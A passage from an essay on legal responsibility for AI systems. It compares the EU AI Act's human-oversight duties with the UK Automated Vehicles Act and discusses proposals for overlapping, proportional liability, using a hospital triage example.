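These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. The hospital's ordering agent would probably not be covered, because keeping a stockroom full is not on the list of high-risk uses, even though a shortage of supplies can injure a patient.

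Suppose instead that the hospital uses software to rank emergency patients. It trains a nurse, puts her in charge of overseeing the software, and gives her authority to change the rankings. One night the software gives a man with mild chest pain a low ranking. The nurse looks at his record, sees nothing wrong with the ranking, and leaves it unchanged. He then has a heart attack in the waiting room.

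Perhaps nobody breached a duty. The provider built software that the nurse could override, the hospital chose a nurse who was competent to oversee it, and she used her judgement. The AI Act gives the man a right to an explanation of the software's role in the decision, but no right to compensation. To get compensation, he would have to prove negligence under national law or a defect in the software under the EU's new product liability rules.

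How regulators read "authority" and "support" will largely determine whether Article 26 does more than name a person at the end of the chain. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, a study of the documents that led to the Act, treats the ability to bring about the desired outcome as a basic requirement for forward-looking responsibility. Article 26 comes close to that requirement and covers several of the conditions for a real role, but it sets no limit on how many cases one person oversees. Two nurses could have the same certificate and the same override button, but in an eight-hour shift, one with 60 patients would have eight minutes for each, while one with 240 would have two.

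Knowing about over-reliance doesn't do much to prevent it either, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training in AI and still did worse when the chatbot misled them. An inspector can easily check that a hospital has trained its overseers, but it is harder to find out whether they catch errors. The hospital itself may not know if it never tests them with planted errors.

The Articles improve on the law in Tempe because they place duties on the organisations that build the system and choose the overseer. If the hospital gave the nurse 240 patients, a regulator could hold that it had denied her the necessary support. But if regulators check only for certificates, the nurse will be the only person whose conduct anyone examines closely.

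| Question | Automated Vehicles Act | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it assign care, monitoring and repair? | Yes, though the government decides whether to order repair | Care and monitoring, but hardly any repair |
| Does the duty holder have the means? | The self-driving entity should, if it controls the software; the nominated individual may not | The overseer has the authority, but may lack the time |
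| What happens when harm occurs without breach? | The insurer pays if the car caused the accident, and the company may still face sanctions | The victim may get an explanation, but has to look for money elsewhere |

### One bearer or several

Both laws divide duties among several parties. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) argues that this approach is right and that compensation law should go further. It defines a liability gap as a mismatch between legal liability and moral responsibility. A gap can arise because nobody is liable, because the wrong person is liable, or because several parties blame one another and all escape liability.

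In Custers and colleagues' main example, a drone that learns in use swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft and crashes into someone on the ground. The operator could not influence the swerve, and the manufacturer can reply that the drone did what it was supposed to do. The usual approach treats design, deployment and use as separate stages and looks for the one where something went wrong. Custers and colleagues think the stages overlap, because developers keep updating such systems and learn from the people who use them. Many parties therefore have some control, though none has full control. All of them could have thought about where a swerving drone might come down, and all benefit from flying it.

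They would therefore presume that everyone involved is liable, except those who can prove they had no control at all. A court would then divide the liability according to how much control or influence each party had. Some duties would also be partial. An engineer who spots a risk she cannot remove still has to tell someone who can. In the hospital case, a vendor engineer who suspected trouble with transfers would have to warn the hospital, even though she could not change its bed agent.

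The best argument for overlapping duties is that when only one party bears a duty, the others have a reason to be less careful. If only the vendor had to pay for shortages, for example, the hospital could watch for them less closely. Overlapping duties also differ from a rule that all staff must watch for shortages, because each party has to answer for its own part.

Custers and colleagues acknowledge that, under their proposal, companies might innovate less, argue endlessly about their shares, and avoid learning how a system works so that they can deny having had any control over it. The proposal helps least with highly autonomous systems, over which nobody may have had much control.

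Dividing liability in proportion can also leave the victim without full compensation. Suppose the patient loses £100,000, and a court assigns half the liability to the vendor, 30 per cent to the hospital and 20 per cent to the supplier. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the patient receives only £50,000. Under the older rule of *joint and several liability*, which Custers and colleagues reject, the patient could claim the full sum from the hospital, which would bear the risk that the vendor cannot pay. The presumption of liability would also be harsh on someone like the ward manager, who had a little control and used it well, unless it applied only to organisations.

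The Automated Vehicles Act avoids the first problem by separating the victim's claim from the division of responsibility. The cyclist claims from one insurer, and the companies' duties overlap. In the case of the taxi with the dirty sensor, the self-driving entity escapes sanctions for the infraction only if the operator's failure "wholly caused" it. If the software should also have noticed the dirt and stopped the car, the government can act against both companies.

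A similar arrangement would suit the hospital. Its insurer would pay the patient in full and then recover part of the money from the vendor and the supplier. To work out how much each owes, the insurer would need records of what each agent did and when. Motor insurers have the same need, and Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to vehicle data among the most significant issues that the British regulations have yet to settle.
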